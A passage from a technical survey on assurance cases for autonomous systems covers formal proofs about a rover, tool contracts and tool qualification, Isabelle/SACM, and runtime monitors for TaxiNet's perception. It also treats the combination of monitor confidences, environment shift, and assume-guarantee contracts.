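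$$H\big((\text{recharge} \land (Y\,\neg\text{recharge} \lor \text{FTP})) \Rightarrow \text{goal} = \text{chargePosition}\big)$$

$H$ means "at every step so far", $Y$ means "one step earlier", and FTP is true only at the first step. The formula therefore requires the charging station to be the goal only at the moment the flag turns on. If the rover chose a hot point one step later, while the flag was on, the formula would still be true. The English sentence could apply either to that moment or to the whole time the flag is on, and a person has to decide which meaning is safe. Bourbouh and colleagues report that many requirements looked straightforward until they tried to formalise them.

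Checking consistency also took manual work. The design existed as a description in AdvoCATE, a Simulink model, Lustre code and a model in Event-B, another formal language. The team reviewed the models by hand where no automatic comparison was available. They had also changed the design to suit the tools, for example by numbering the grid cells instead of using x and y coordinates. If a real rover's software used coordinates, this side claim would have to cover the conversion.

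The three system-level requirements had very different outcomes. Kind 2 proved the battery requirement in under 20 seconds, because only the battery monitor and the hardware interface affect it. The requirement to visit all hot points involves a loop between the interface and the component that chooses destinations. Kind 2 proved it in minutes for a 3×3 grid and in hours for a 4×4 grid, but didn't finish for larger grids after several days.

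The team couldn't prove the collision requirement for the whole system, because it depends on the vision component and they had no CoCoSim model of that component. They used Event-B to prove something narrower about the planner, which computes the rover's routes:

$$\forall p, x:\ (p \in \text{PlanSet} \land x \in p) \Rightarrow x \notin \text{Obs}$$

In words, no route $p$ in the planner's set of routes contains a cell $x$ with a known obstacle. The rover's vision component supplies the list of known obstacles. If the camera misses a crate, the crate's cell isn't on the list, and the planner can send the rover into the crate without violating the formula.

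An honest safety case has to word each claim to match its result:

| Requirement | Outcome | What the developers can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Proof in under 20 seconds | The modelled rover never runs out of battery if the battery monitor and the interface keep their contracts. |
| Hot points | Proof for grids up to 4×4 | On a grid of at most 4×4 cells, the modelled rover visits every reachable hot point if its components keep their contracts. |
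| Collisions | Proof about the planner only | The modelled planner never returns a route through a cell on its obstacle list. The claim that the rover doesn't collide remains open. |

The result for small grids doesn't show that the rover would succeed on a large one. Without obstacles or diagonal moves, the trip from one corner to the opposite one takes 6 moves on a 4×4 grid and 38 on a 20×20 grid, so a battery that lasts for the first trip may run out on the second. But a timeout isn't a counterexample, so the claim about larger grids is neither proved nor refuted. The developers can restrict the rover to small grids or look for other evidence.

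Some requirements were unsuitable for proof from the start. One was that the rover's recognised position must match its actual physical position, which Bourbouh and colleagues say needs a physical test. In practice, all the claims in the table depend on this requirement, because a rover that is wrong about its position can be off a safe route while appearing to follow it.

None of these proofs covers a trained component. In a real rover, the vision system is the part most likely to contain one, but the study had no model of that system. The study therefore shows how to combine proofs about the conventional parts of a robot, but its argument does not extend to perception.

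### A contract for the tool

Bourbouh and colleagues assigned four experts to the case study and found that the experts had to cooperate intensively to fit the results into the safety case. Much of the work was identifying each tool's assumptions, and the experts did most of it ad hoc.

Tool contracts, a method from 2023, make this more systematic. An expert describes a verification tool the same way as a system component, with assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The contract has blanks for the particular inputs and outputs, which developers fill in each time they use the tool. They can then check whether they used it as intended. A GSN pattern converts the completed contract into a branch of the assurance case. The method's developers demonstrated it with two formal tools that check properties of neural networks for aircraft.

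*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* describes the kind of work that such a contract could cover. It reports how the verifier Venus was used to analyse two neural network-based systems from Boeing. The aim was to find conditions under which the systems operate safely, or counterexamples that show when safety can't be guaranteed.

A contract for a network verifier might contain these assumptions:

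- The file contains the same network, with the same weights, as the aircraft's computer.
- The network uses only operations that the verifier supports.
- The ranges in the property use the same scale as the network's inputs.

The guarantee might be that, if the verifier returns "safe", no input in those ranges violates the property in exact arithmetic. The argument needs a separate claim about rounding on the aircraft's computer.

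The assumption about scale is easy to overlook. Developers often rescale a network's inputs to match the average and spread of the training data, usually in code outside the network file. Suppose the software subtracts 2,000 feet from the altitude and divides by 500 before passing it to the network. Altitudes from 1,000 to 3,000 feet then reach the network as numbers from −2 to 2. If an engineer enters "1,000 to 3,000" in the verifier, the result will apply to inputs that the network never receives in flight.

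A program can check some assumptions, such as whether the verifier supports all the operations in the network file. A person has to check others, such as whether 1,000 to 3,000 feet covers all the altitudes at which pilots will use the system, because the file doesn't contain that information.

### Why trust the tool?

A contract states what a tool is supposed to guarantee, but a faulty tool can have the same contract as a good one. This is a practical problem, since leading network verifiers have produced false proofs in recent contests. Tinelli (2015) explains in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* that formal tools in general are prone to errors because they are complex, and that they often rely on formal tools from third parties.

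In aviation, DO-178C is the main guidance document for airborne software. Its supplement DO-333 explains how developers can use formal methods to meet DO-178C's objectives, and DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means showing that a software tool is dependable enough for its intended use. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, developers generally have to qualify a tool if they use it to create certification evidence, but they have rarely done so for formal tools.

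*Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* gives the example of software that selects the mode of an aircraft's flight guidance system. One requirement is that exactly one mode is active. Developers can use a model checker to show that the detailed requirements comply with the higher-level ones, and count this towards the objectives of DO-178C. The case for certification then depends partly on the checker being dependable.

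The rigour required of a tool depends on what could go wrong. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* reproduces a five-level scheme in which level 1 is the most demanding. For the most critical software, a code generator needs level 1 because it can put an error into the aircraft. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it needs level 5, unless the developers also use its result to reduce or skip another check, in which case it needs level 4.

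The same source warns against taking credit for more than a verification activity was meant to show. For example, a proof that source code meets its detailed requirements doesn't justify cancelling tests on the aircraft's processor, because those tests can reveal compiler faults, which the proof doesn't cover.

Developers don't always have to qualify the most complicated part of a tool. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues produced a qualification package for Kind 2, the model checker from the rover study, and also demonstrated an alternative. Kind 2 can record its proof in a certificate, which a separate, qualified program checks. Finding a proof can require elaborate search methods, but checking a finished one is much simpler. If Kind 2 makes a mistake, the checker should reject the certificate, so developers don't have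 to trust Kind 2.

For the rover, such a certificate could confirm that the Lustre code has the property, but not that CoCoSim translated the Simulink model into Lustre correctly. Bourbouh and colleagues argued separately that the translation was correct. The *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by researchers working for NASA, covers the wider problem, including a simulated qualification of two tool sets and ways to reduce the risk in chains of formal tools.

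Tool qualification also does not show that the developers checked the right property. Denney and Pai criticise it for relying on objectives for the development process, which leaves the link to safety implicit, and they see their unfolded arguments as a complement to it. In the Swift case, the links from requirements to proofs correspond to DO-333 objectives on covering all the requirements, and the links from code to requirements correspond to an objective on traceability. The same diagram can therefore help with certification and show why a proof matters for safety.

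### When a computer checks the argument

AutoCert and Kind 2 check software or models of software. Isabelle/SACM also checks the assurance case that cites the proofs. In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020) combined Isabelle with the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of the proofs people write in it. SACM is an international standard for representing assurance cases as data.

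In Isabelle, the user writes an assurance case as text, with commands such as "Claim", "Inference" and "Evidence". A claim can be an ordinary English sentence, and it can include links to theorems, definitions and other claims. Isabelle checks the text as the user types, and reports an error if a link points to something that doesn't exist or if the user puts evidence where the standard requires a claim. If a claim is missing, every part of the argument that refers to it also fails.

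Foster and colleagues tested this on Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area and a well-known example in formal methods. Their model has 60 state variables and 38 main operations, and they proved several hundred obligations about it. They verified three of the six security requirements, including the requirement that an alarm sounds if the door stays open too long.

*Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM*, by Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), applies the tool to an underwater vehicle that does maintenance work in a pond. The vehicle's safety controller sits between the operator and the autopilot, slows the vehicle near obstacles and steers it away from collisions. The team added physical units to Isabelle, so an author who adds a distance to a speed gets an error message. Isabelle also reports an error if the argument cites an unproved theorem.

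These checks catch mistakes that human reviewers easily miss in a long document, but they don't show that the argument is convincing. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) separates the model from reality much as Kaur and colleagues did, with one claim that the formal model is valid and another that the model satisfies the formal requirement. It adds a third claim, that the formal requirement correctly expresses the English one. Isabelle can prove only that the model satisfies the formal requirement. In the Tokeneer case, the claim about the English requirement is labelled "assumed", and people have to support it by review. DO-333 also calls for human review to establish that requirements are correctly defined.

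The underwater vehicle example shows why this review is necessary. According to the English requirements, the vehicle may enter its main operating mode if its speed is less than 0.1 m/s. The formal model also allows it to enter that mode at exactly 0.1 m/s. The difference is harmless in practice, but Isabelle can't detect it, because Isabelle doesn't interpret the English sentence.

A formal requirement can also hold only because of how the system was modelled. One of Tokeneer's requirements is that the door unlocks automatically only close to the times when the user may enter. In the original formalisation, the system's internal clock doesn't advance during the unlocking operation, so a statement about time can hold simply because the clock is fixed. Isabelle would accept a proof of such a statement, but Foster and colleagues spotted the problem and left this requirement unproved.

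Isabelle/SACM doesn't check whether one claim follows from another, either. Its developers kept the claims outside Isabelle's logic so that authors could write them in ordinary language. The published Tokeneer argument appears to have one inference backwards. The text gives "Tokeneer satisfies the English requirement" as the premise and "the formal requirement is proved" as the conclusion, but the diagram of the same argument has them the right way round. Isabelle reported no error because it requires only that the premise and conclusion of an inference both be claims.

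Another option is to translate the reasoning itself into logic. *Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation* recommends that the reasoning in a case approach the standard of mathematical proof, even if the evidence it starts from is uncertain. A computer could then reject the factory press argument if it omitted the claim that the hazard list is complete. But the computer couldn't check whether the list is complete, and *Formal Assurance Arguments* questions whether this kind of formalisation is worthwhile.

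Machine-checked arguments have the same difficulty with physical facts. The underwater vehicle's controller treats anywhere within 300 mm of an obstacle as an exclusion zone. Its formal definition assumes that the pond walls are on the list of obstacles, and the model assumes that the sensors supply correct distances. If nobody adds the walls to the list, the vehicle can hit a wall even though Isabelle still shows every theorem as proved.

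## What happens to the assumptions?

The proofs about the underwater vehicle assume that the pond walls are on its list of obstacles. Developers can derive an assumption like this from what another component guarantees, support it with tests, monitor it while the system runs, or openly accept it without evidence.

A proof about the controller in the car with automatic emergency braking might assume that the filtered distance is always within one metre of the true distance. The filter outputs the median of three readings, from the radar, the laser sensor and the learned camera system, so its output is within one metre of the true distance whenever at least two of the readings are. If the makers of the radar and the laser sensor can both guarantee that accuracy, the developers can derive the assumption from those guarantees, however badly the camera system performs.

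Without such guarantees, a test team can drive the car towards other vehicles and compare the filtered distance with the surveyed distance. 10,000 accurate readings can support a claim such as that at least 99.9% of readings are within a metre under the test conditions, but they don't show that every reading will be accurate. A proof that assumes every reading is accurate can't use this weaker claim, so the developers would need an analysis that accepts error rates.

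A runtime monitor could compare the radar with the laser sensor. Two readings that are both within one metre of the truth differ by at most two metres, so a larger difference shows that at least one of them is off by more than a metre. The car can then slow down or alert the driver. The monitor can't detect an error that is the same in both sensors.

The developers cannot control some conditions, for example that a garage refits the radar facing straight ahead after a repair. They can accept such a condition as an assumption or turn it into a rule for users, like the clothing rule for workers near the infrared camera.

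### Goal or assumption?

In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. SCSC's rules let a goal or strategy link to an assumption as context, but no link can start from an assumption. If the developers have a test report that supports an assumption, they therefore cannot connect the two in the diagram.

An assumption that needs evidence should therefore be a goal. The four options then look like this in a diagram:

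- For a derived assumption, the goal "the filtered distance is within one metre of the true distance" rests on goals about the radar, the laser sensor and the filter.
- For a tested assumption, the goal states what the tests can support, and a solution below it refers to the test report.
- For a monitored assumption, the goal is that the car stays safe when the assumption fails. Below it are two more goals: that the monitor notices the failure in time, and that the car's response is safe. The evidence has to exist before the car goes on sale, so it comes from trials of the monitor, not from its later alarms.
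- For an accepted assumption, the diagram shows an oval marked "A", with nothing below it.

Developers who plan to collect evidence for a claim later should write it as a goal with a hollow diamond, rather than as an assumption in an oval, so that a reviewer can see that the evidence is missing.

Under SCSC's rule, an assumption applies to the entire argument below the element it is attached to, so authors don't repeat it further down. A reviewer who sees only a lower part of a large diagram can easily miss the assumption.

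### What published proofs assume

Developers have to know about an assumption before they can treat it. Li and colleagues studied how well researchers state their assumptions. They collected 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (checking and protecting a system while it operates). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

The researchers used grounded theory, a method that develops categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. They first marked passages that state a guarantee, a condition for it, or what happens if the condition fails, looking for words such as "assume", "given" and "provided that". They then developed 14 tags for assumptions and nine for guarantees, allowing several tags per passage, and grouped the assumption tags into four categories. To check consistency, two people coded a sample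 of 10–20%.

| Category | Share of assumption tags | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations describe the vehicle accurately enough. |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other road users behave within certain limits. |
| Physical | 18.7% | The system starts in a given set of states. |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | The sensor noise stays below a bound. |

The most common tag was system abstraction (35.5%), which covers properties of the chosen mathematical representation, such as smoothness. Model validity followed with 14.3%. The only other two tags in the modelling category are both about neural networks, so together they account for just 4.0%.

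Some of the papers don't involve networks, so that figure alone doesn't show that researchers leave out assumptions about them. But Li and colleagues also found that most guarantees for systems with networks came only with general modelling assumptions. For example, a paper might treat the network as a smooth function without stating any property of the particular network. If the guarantee later fails, nobody can tell from the paper whether the network was responsible.

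Perception assumptions were also scarce for safety guarantees, where they matter most. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of its conditions than of those for performance or feasibility. One paper did state its sensing assumption precisely, allowing at most *k* missing measurements in any *m* successive ones, which a monitor can check by counting.

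Li and colleagues warn that the survey's "system abstraction" tag may have become a catch-all that absorbed some assumptions about sensors and networks. Researchers may also have left out assumptions to save space, and industrial projects may document theirs better than academic papers do. The survey is therefore much better evidence about published proofs than about deployed systems.

Li and colleagues make four recommendations to researchers who publish guarantees:

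- State whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts. If it does, describe the shape and size of the set of initial states, and show how the result changes with its size.
- State what the guarantee requires of sensors and perception, such as limits on noise and delay or a minimum detection rate for safety-critical objects. Show how the result changes when these requirements are tighter or looser.
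- Give at least a few numbers about the network, such as its calibration error, the limits of its operating domain, or a Lipschitz bound (a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes).
- Report uncertainty in a fixed format that names each source of randomness and the accepted risk.

For the last of these, they suggest the following form:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

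The inner probability covers chance during operation ($\Omega$), and the outer one covers chance in collecting the data ($\mathcal{D}$). Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If a team repeated its data collection many times, the system would meet the guarantee on at least 99% of its runs in at least 95% of those repetitions. A single figure such as "99% safe" would leave out the possibility that the team happened to collect unrepresentative data.

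### The weakest assumption that keeps an aircraft on the taxiway

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It takes a camera picture of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

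Developers normally start with an assumption about perception, such as "the estimate is within one metre", and then try to prove that the system is safe under that assumption. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead computed the assumption from the safety requirements.

One study split an aircraft system into two parts, one containing the controller and the aircraft's motion and the other containing the camera and neural network. A model checker confirmed that the first part is safe if all the network's estimates are correct. The study then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and worked backwards from the unsafe states, marking every state from which no estimate could prevent an accident. The sequences of estimates that avoid all these states form the weakest assumption. Any network that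 satisfies it keeps the modelled aircraft safe, and any network that violates it can lead to an unsafe state.

In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft is in the left, middle or right band of the taxiway and points left, straight or right. Suppose it is in the middle and points straight ahead, but the network reports that it points left. The controller steers right, which takes the aircraft into the right band, pointing right. It now has to steer left. Only three reports make the controller do that:

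- middle band, pointing right
- right band, pointing straight
- right band, pointing right

If the network gives any report other than the three safe ones, the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Two of the three safe reports are wrong, so the assumption allows the network to make errors, provided they don't lead to a dangerous steering command.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets this assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody has a precise mathematical model of the camera, the light and the weather. They propose using the assumption in two other ways.

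One use of the assumption is as a runtime monitor, which follows the network's sequence of reports and stops the system when a report violates the assumption. The monitor can't use the aircraft's true position, because the system relies on the network to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a version of the assumption that refers only to the reports. This version is stricter than the full one, and for some systems it might be so strict that no sequence of reports satisfies it.

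The monitor is much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. With three bands, the monitor has 7 states and the model has 99. With 101 bands, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709. A laptop computed the 101-band monitor in 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to confirm that the modelled aircraft with the monitor never violates either safety requirement.

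A drawback is that the monitor may stop the aircraft often. With the error rates in the published three-band model, the network causes a mistaken right turn from the centre line 29% of the time. After such a turn, its next report fails to produce the necessary left turn 26% of the time. These two errors alone would trigger the monitor by the second report in almost 8% of runs. The probability of an alarm approaches 1 as runs get longer, although it rises more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

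The guarantee is therefore that the modelled aircraft either stays within its limits or stops. Stopping may be acceptable on a taxiway, but an aircraft about to land can't do that. A safety case that relies on such a monitor needs a separate goal about what happens after an alarm.

The assumption can also serve as a set of local specifications, which apply to one picture at a time. In the example above, the network must give one of the three safe reports for each picture taken when the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the centre line and pointing about 12 to 35 degrees to the right. A network that meets all the local specifications also meets the assumption, but a test can check them only on the pictures in the test set.

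Local specifications make better test criteria than accuracy because they separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. The project's industrial partner uses them to help define the network's requirements. The specifications could also make training easier, since the network would have more than one acceptable answer, but Păsăreanu and colleagues left this for future work.

### Measured error rates instead of a strict assumption

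A companion study by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, treats TaxiNet's errors as a matter of probability. The team ran the network on 11,108 labelled pictures and counted how often it confused one state with another. These are the results for the heading:

| True heading | Pictures | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
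|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network chose the correct heading out of three for 69.99% of the pictures, and the correct position band out of five for 62.39%. It was least accurate at the edges of the taxiway, where an error is most likely to take the aircraft off it. It recognised the central band in 84% of cases, but the outermost band on the right in only 36% and the outermost band on the left in only 25%.

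In the team's PRISM model of the whole system, these rates replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a report at random, with probabilities that depend on the true state, then the controller reacts and the aircraft moves. In the published model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line mistakenly turns right at the first step with a probability of 26.6%. It then turns right again at the second step with a probability of 3.7%, which takes it past the limit of 35 degrees. The probability of this accident is the product of the two, about 1%.

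The team also added a guard, a set of rules for detecting activity in individual neurons that tends to accompany wrong estimates. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. Of the 11,108 pictures, 82.1% passed. On these, accuracy rose to 76% for the heading and 65.78% for the position. With these rates, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.4% for the two right turns, so modest gains in accuracy more than halve the probability of this accident.

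In the model, the guard hardly ever aborts the run, because ten failures in a row have a probability of $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But this assumes that the ten pictures are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for the braking car's camera.

Error rates estimated from a finite set of pictures are uncertain. The team tried to calculate confidence intervals for the accident probabilities, but the tool couldn't get beyond four steps within two hours, whereas PRISM calculated a single estimate for 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds. Even for four steps, the team had to leave out confusions that never occurred in the data. Including them in a smaller calculation barely changed the result. Still, the network never mistook the far left for the right in only 398 pictures, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%.

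This study replaces the assumption that the network's reports are always safe with the assumptions that the pictures are representative and that operating conditions don't drift away from those in the pictures. A safety case should treat both as goals rather than assumptions, because evidence about airports, seasons and times of day can support or refute them.

### Combining several monitors

A proof usually relies on more than one assumption, and a monitor often can't determine with certainty whether an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to combine the outputs of several uncertain monitors into one estimate of whether the proof still applies.

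The developers first verify the system and write a logical formula, sufficient for safety, over the assumptions. The formula $A_1 \land A_2$ means that both assumptions must hold. With redundant sensors, the formula might be $A_1 \lor A_2$, meaning that one assumption is enough.

The next step is to build a monitor for each assumption. Its output is a confidence between 0 and 1, and the developers calibrate it on recorded data. A monitor is well calibrated if the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases in which the monitor outputs 0.8. For safety, it matters in which direction the monitor is wrong, because too little confidence causes false alarms but too much causes missed ones. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore introduce a measure of the worst overconfidence, the conservative calibration error:

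$$\max_{p}\,\big[p - \Pr(A \mid M = p)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the monitor's output and $A$ is the assumption. If the assumption holds in only 60% of the cases where the monitor outputs 0.8, this error is at least 0.2.

Finally, a function combines the monitors' outputs. For $A_1 \land A_2$, the simplest suitable function is the product, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried a weighted average and the square of the product, as well as logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate, which both learn from joint recordings of all the monitors.

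The framework was tested on two systems with neural network controllers. One was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Here it had to reach the top within 110 steps. The proof assumed that the starting conditions and sensor errors were suitable ($A_1$) and that the car's motion was consistent with the model ($A_2$), but in some of the 2,002 runs the hill was steeper than the modeled one.

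The underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and has to stay 10 to 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. The proof assumed a suitable position and heading ($A_1$) and motion consistent with the model ($A_2$). The 194 runs used a detailed simulator instead of the real vehicle. In a third of them, on average, a fin got stuck and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. "Ranking" is the probability that a monitor assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Error" is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

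| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: error | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| $A_2$ alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination ranked cases better than either monitor alone, partly because the assumptions were closely tied to safety. When they failed, the car still succeeded in only 18% of cases, and the vehicle stayed safe in only 6%. If an assumption is much stricter than necessary, the system often stays safe even when the assumption fails, and the monitor mostly produces false alarms.

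Ruchkin and colleagues also proved limits on the calibration error. If the worst calibration errors of two monitors are at most $e_1$ and $e_2$, the average error of their product is at most:

$$\max\Big[4e_1e_2,\ \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\Big]$$

This bound requires three further conditions:

- For a given combined confidence, whether one assumption holds is independent of whether the other does.
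- Once an assumption's own monitor has given its output, the combined confidence contains no further information about that assumption.
- Knowing the combined confidence doesn't increase the variance of either monitor's output.

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the bound is about 0.14, which would be useful. The monitors in the experiments were much worse, and their worst measured errors put the bound above 0.5 for the car and above 0.85 for the vehicle. The product's measured average error in predicting the assumptions was only about 0.1 in both cases. That measured error could serve as evidence in a safety case, but the theorem adds almost nothing for monitors of this quality.

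The bound also concerns only the assumptions. To estimate safety itself, developers have to add two more terms, one for safe behaviour that the model doesn't cover and one for safe behaviour that the assumptions exclude. All the bounds for combining monitors apply only to two assumptions joined by "and".

Independence is the condition most likely to fail in practice. If fog disables two redundant sensors together, calculating their combined confidence as if they failed independently gives a result that is too high. When several assumptions must all hold and share a cause of failure, multiplying their individual confidences gives a result that is too low.

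Ruchkin and colleagues tried to reduce the monitors' overconfidence by penalising it more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the product's worst overconfidence fell from 0.18 to below zero, but its average error rose from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the worst overconfidence stayed at about 0.18, because the monitor for $A_2$ became even more overconfident when its output was above 0.9. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning, rather than to make the final decision about whether a system is safe.

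### When the environment changes

The TaxiNet error rates apply only to conditions like those in the 11,108 pictures. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) deal with a move to a new environment, such as another airport.

The model uses a range for each error rate instead of a single number. In the TaxiNet data, the network recognised the central band in 3,440 of 4,084 pictures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 85%. It recognised the outermost band on the left in 101 of 398 pictures, which gives a much wider interval of about 21% to 30%. A model checker then finds the combination of rates within these ranges that is worst for safety, which gives a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe.

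The developers then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old ranges. This lets them make a nested claim, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe on at least 95% of its runs in the new environment. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the new error rates, but they weaken the safety bound.

This method gives developers evidence that the old data still apply, which they would otherwise have to assume. Peper and colleagues tested it on an artificial route-following task and on a mountain car that estimates its position from images. It reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

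The method gives a separate confidence for each state of the system, and the theorem behind the nested claim applies to the lowest of them. A few states with little data can make the lowest value too small to be useful, so Peper and colleagues recommend the median. But the median can be high even if almost half the states no longer fit. For TaxiNet, these could be the states at the edge of the taxiway. The median is therefore a useful sign that conditions have changed, but it can't support the nested claim in a safety case.

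Every monitor of this kind works with events such as "right band, pointing left", which other software has to produce from sensor readings and network outputs. Zheng and colleagues propose verifying this translation too. For TaxiNet, the translation assigns a distance such as 2.8 metres to a band. If a programmer mixes up left and right there, the monitor checks the wrong sequence of reports, and the proof that it keeps the aircraft on the taxiway no longer applies. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that large AI models could draft monitoring rules from requirements and verification results, though these rules would only be candidates.

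## How do results about parts add up when the parts interact?

Developers rarely analyse a whole car at once. They may have a proof about the controller, test results for the sensors and a data sheet for the brakes, and each relies on conditions that other parts must meet. Contracts state these conditions in a form that lets people and programs check whether the parts are compatible.

### Contracts

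A contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is what a component assumes about its surroundings and $G$ is what it guarantees in return. To calculate with contracts, engineers treat both as sets of behaviours. A behaviour is a complete record of all the signals over time. A component $M$, which is also a set of possible behaviours, satisfies the contract if

$$M \cap A \subseteq G$$

In words, the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. If the assumption fails, the component may do anything.

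Refinement means that one contract can replace another. $(A', G')$ refines $(A, G)$ if

$$A \subseteq A' \quad \text{and} \quad G' \subseteq G$$

A refined contract covers every environment that the original contract covers and guarantees at least as much. For example, a sensor that is accurate to 1 metre in any weather can replace one that is accurate to 2 metres in dry weather.

Composition gives the contract for two components together. The combined guarantee is $G_1 \cap G_2$, and the combined assumption is

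$$A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \overline{(G_1 \cap G_2)}$$

The bar means "all other behaviours". The surroundings then have to satisfy only the assumptions that the two components don't satisfy for each other. The formula applies only if each guarantee has the form "if the assumption holds, then ...".

To get from component guarantees to a system guarantee, developers have to show that:

- each component satisfies its own contract
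- each component's assumption follows from the other guarantees and the stated conditions of use
- the guarantees together imply the system guarantee
- components that rely on each other in a loop can't all fail together

The braking car from Vin and colleagues has three main contracts. The perception system reports the distance to within a given error, the controller commands full braking if that distance is below the danger threshold, and full braking reduces the speed by a given amount. None of these contracts refers to collisions, so the developers may also need to prove that the three together prevent them.

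Contracts also depend on the correct translation of information between components, and Zheng and colleagues propose to verify this translation. Suppose the camera reports the distance to an obstacle from its lens, but the controller is designed to use the distance from the front bumper, which is 1.5 metres further forward. Both contracts use the term "distance to the obstacle", but the car has 1.5 metres less room than the controller calculates.

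### When parts rely on each other

Results about components are easier to combine when the components form a chain. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) proves that the contracts of two components in a chain can be combined if the second component accepts every output the first may produce. The theorem also applies to systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps.

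Contracts are harder to combine when the components depend on each other in a loop. Suppose one component guarantees $p$ if $q$ holds, and the other guarantees $q$ if $p$ holds. Both contracts are also satisfied when $p$ and $q$ are both false, so together they don't establish either. Under the composition formula, the combined assumption is "$p$ or $q$", so something outside the two components has to rule out the case in which $p$ and $q$ are both false.

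Developers can close this gap with an induction over time. They show that $p$ and $q$ hold at the start, and that each guarantee holds for one step longer than the assumption it relies on. If both have held up to now, both therefore hold at the next step. Misra and Chandy used this induction for circular contracts in 1981, according to *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022). *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) adds that each step must leave the components able to meet their guarantees later, so that none enters a "one-way street".

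Physical quantities change continuously, so there is no "next step". Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, therefore distinguish two ways of satisfying a contract:

- **Weak:** if the assumption has held up to time $t$, the guarantee has held up to time $t$.
- **Strong:** the guarantee holds at the start and always lasts slightly longer than the assumption, up to some time $t + \delta$.

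They show that weak satisfaction is enough if there are no loops, but that loops generally require strong satisfaction. A small made-up example shows why. Two quantities start at zero and change at these rates:

$$\dot{x}_1 = 2\sqrt{x_2}, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 2\sqrt{x_1}$$

Each component satisfies the weak contract "if my input stays at zero, my output stays at zero". But $x_1 = x_2 = t^2$ also solves both equations, so both quantities can leave zero together without either moving first. Saoud and colleagues also show that weak satisfaction is enough, even with loops, if the equations of motion are smooth enough and the contracts only require quantities to stay within given sets. The square root is not smooth enough because it is infinitely steep at zero.

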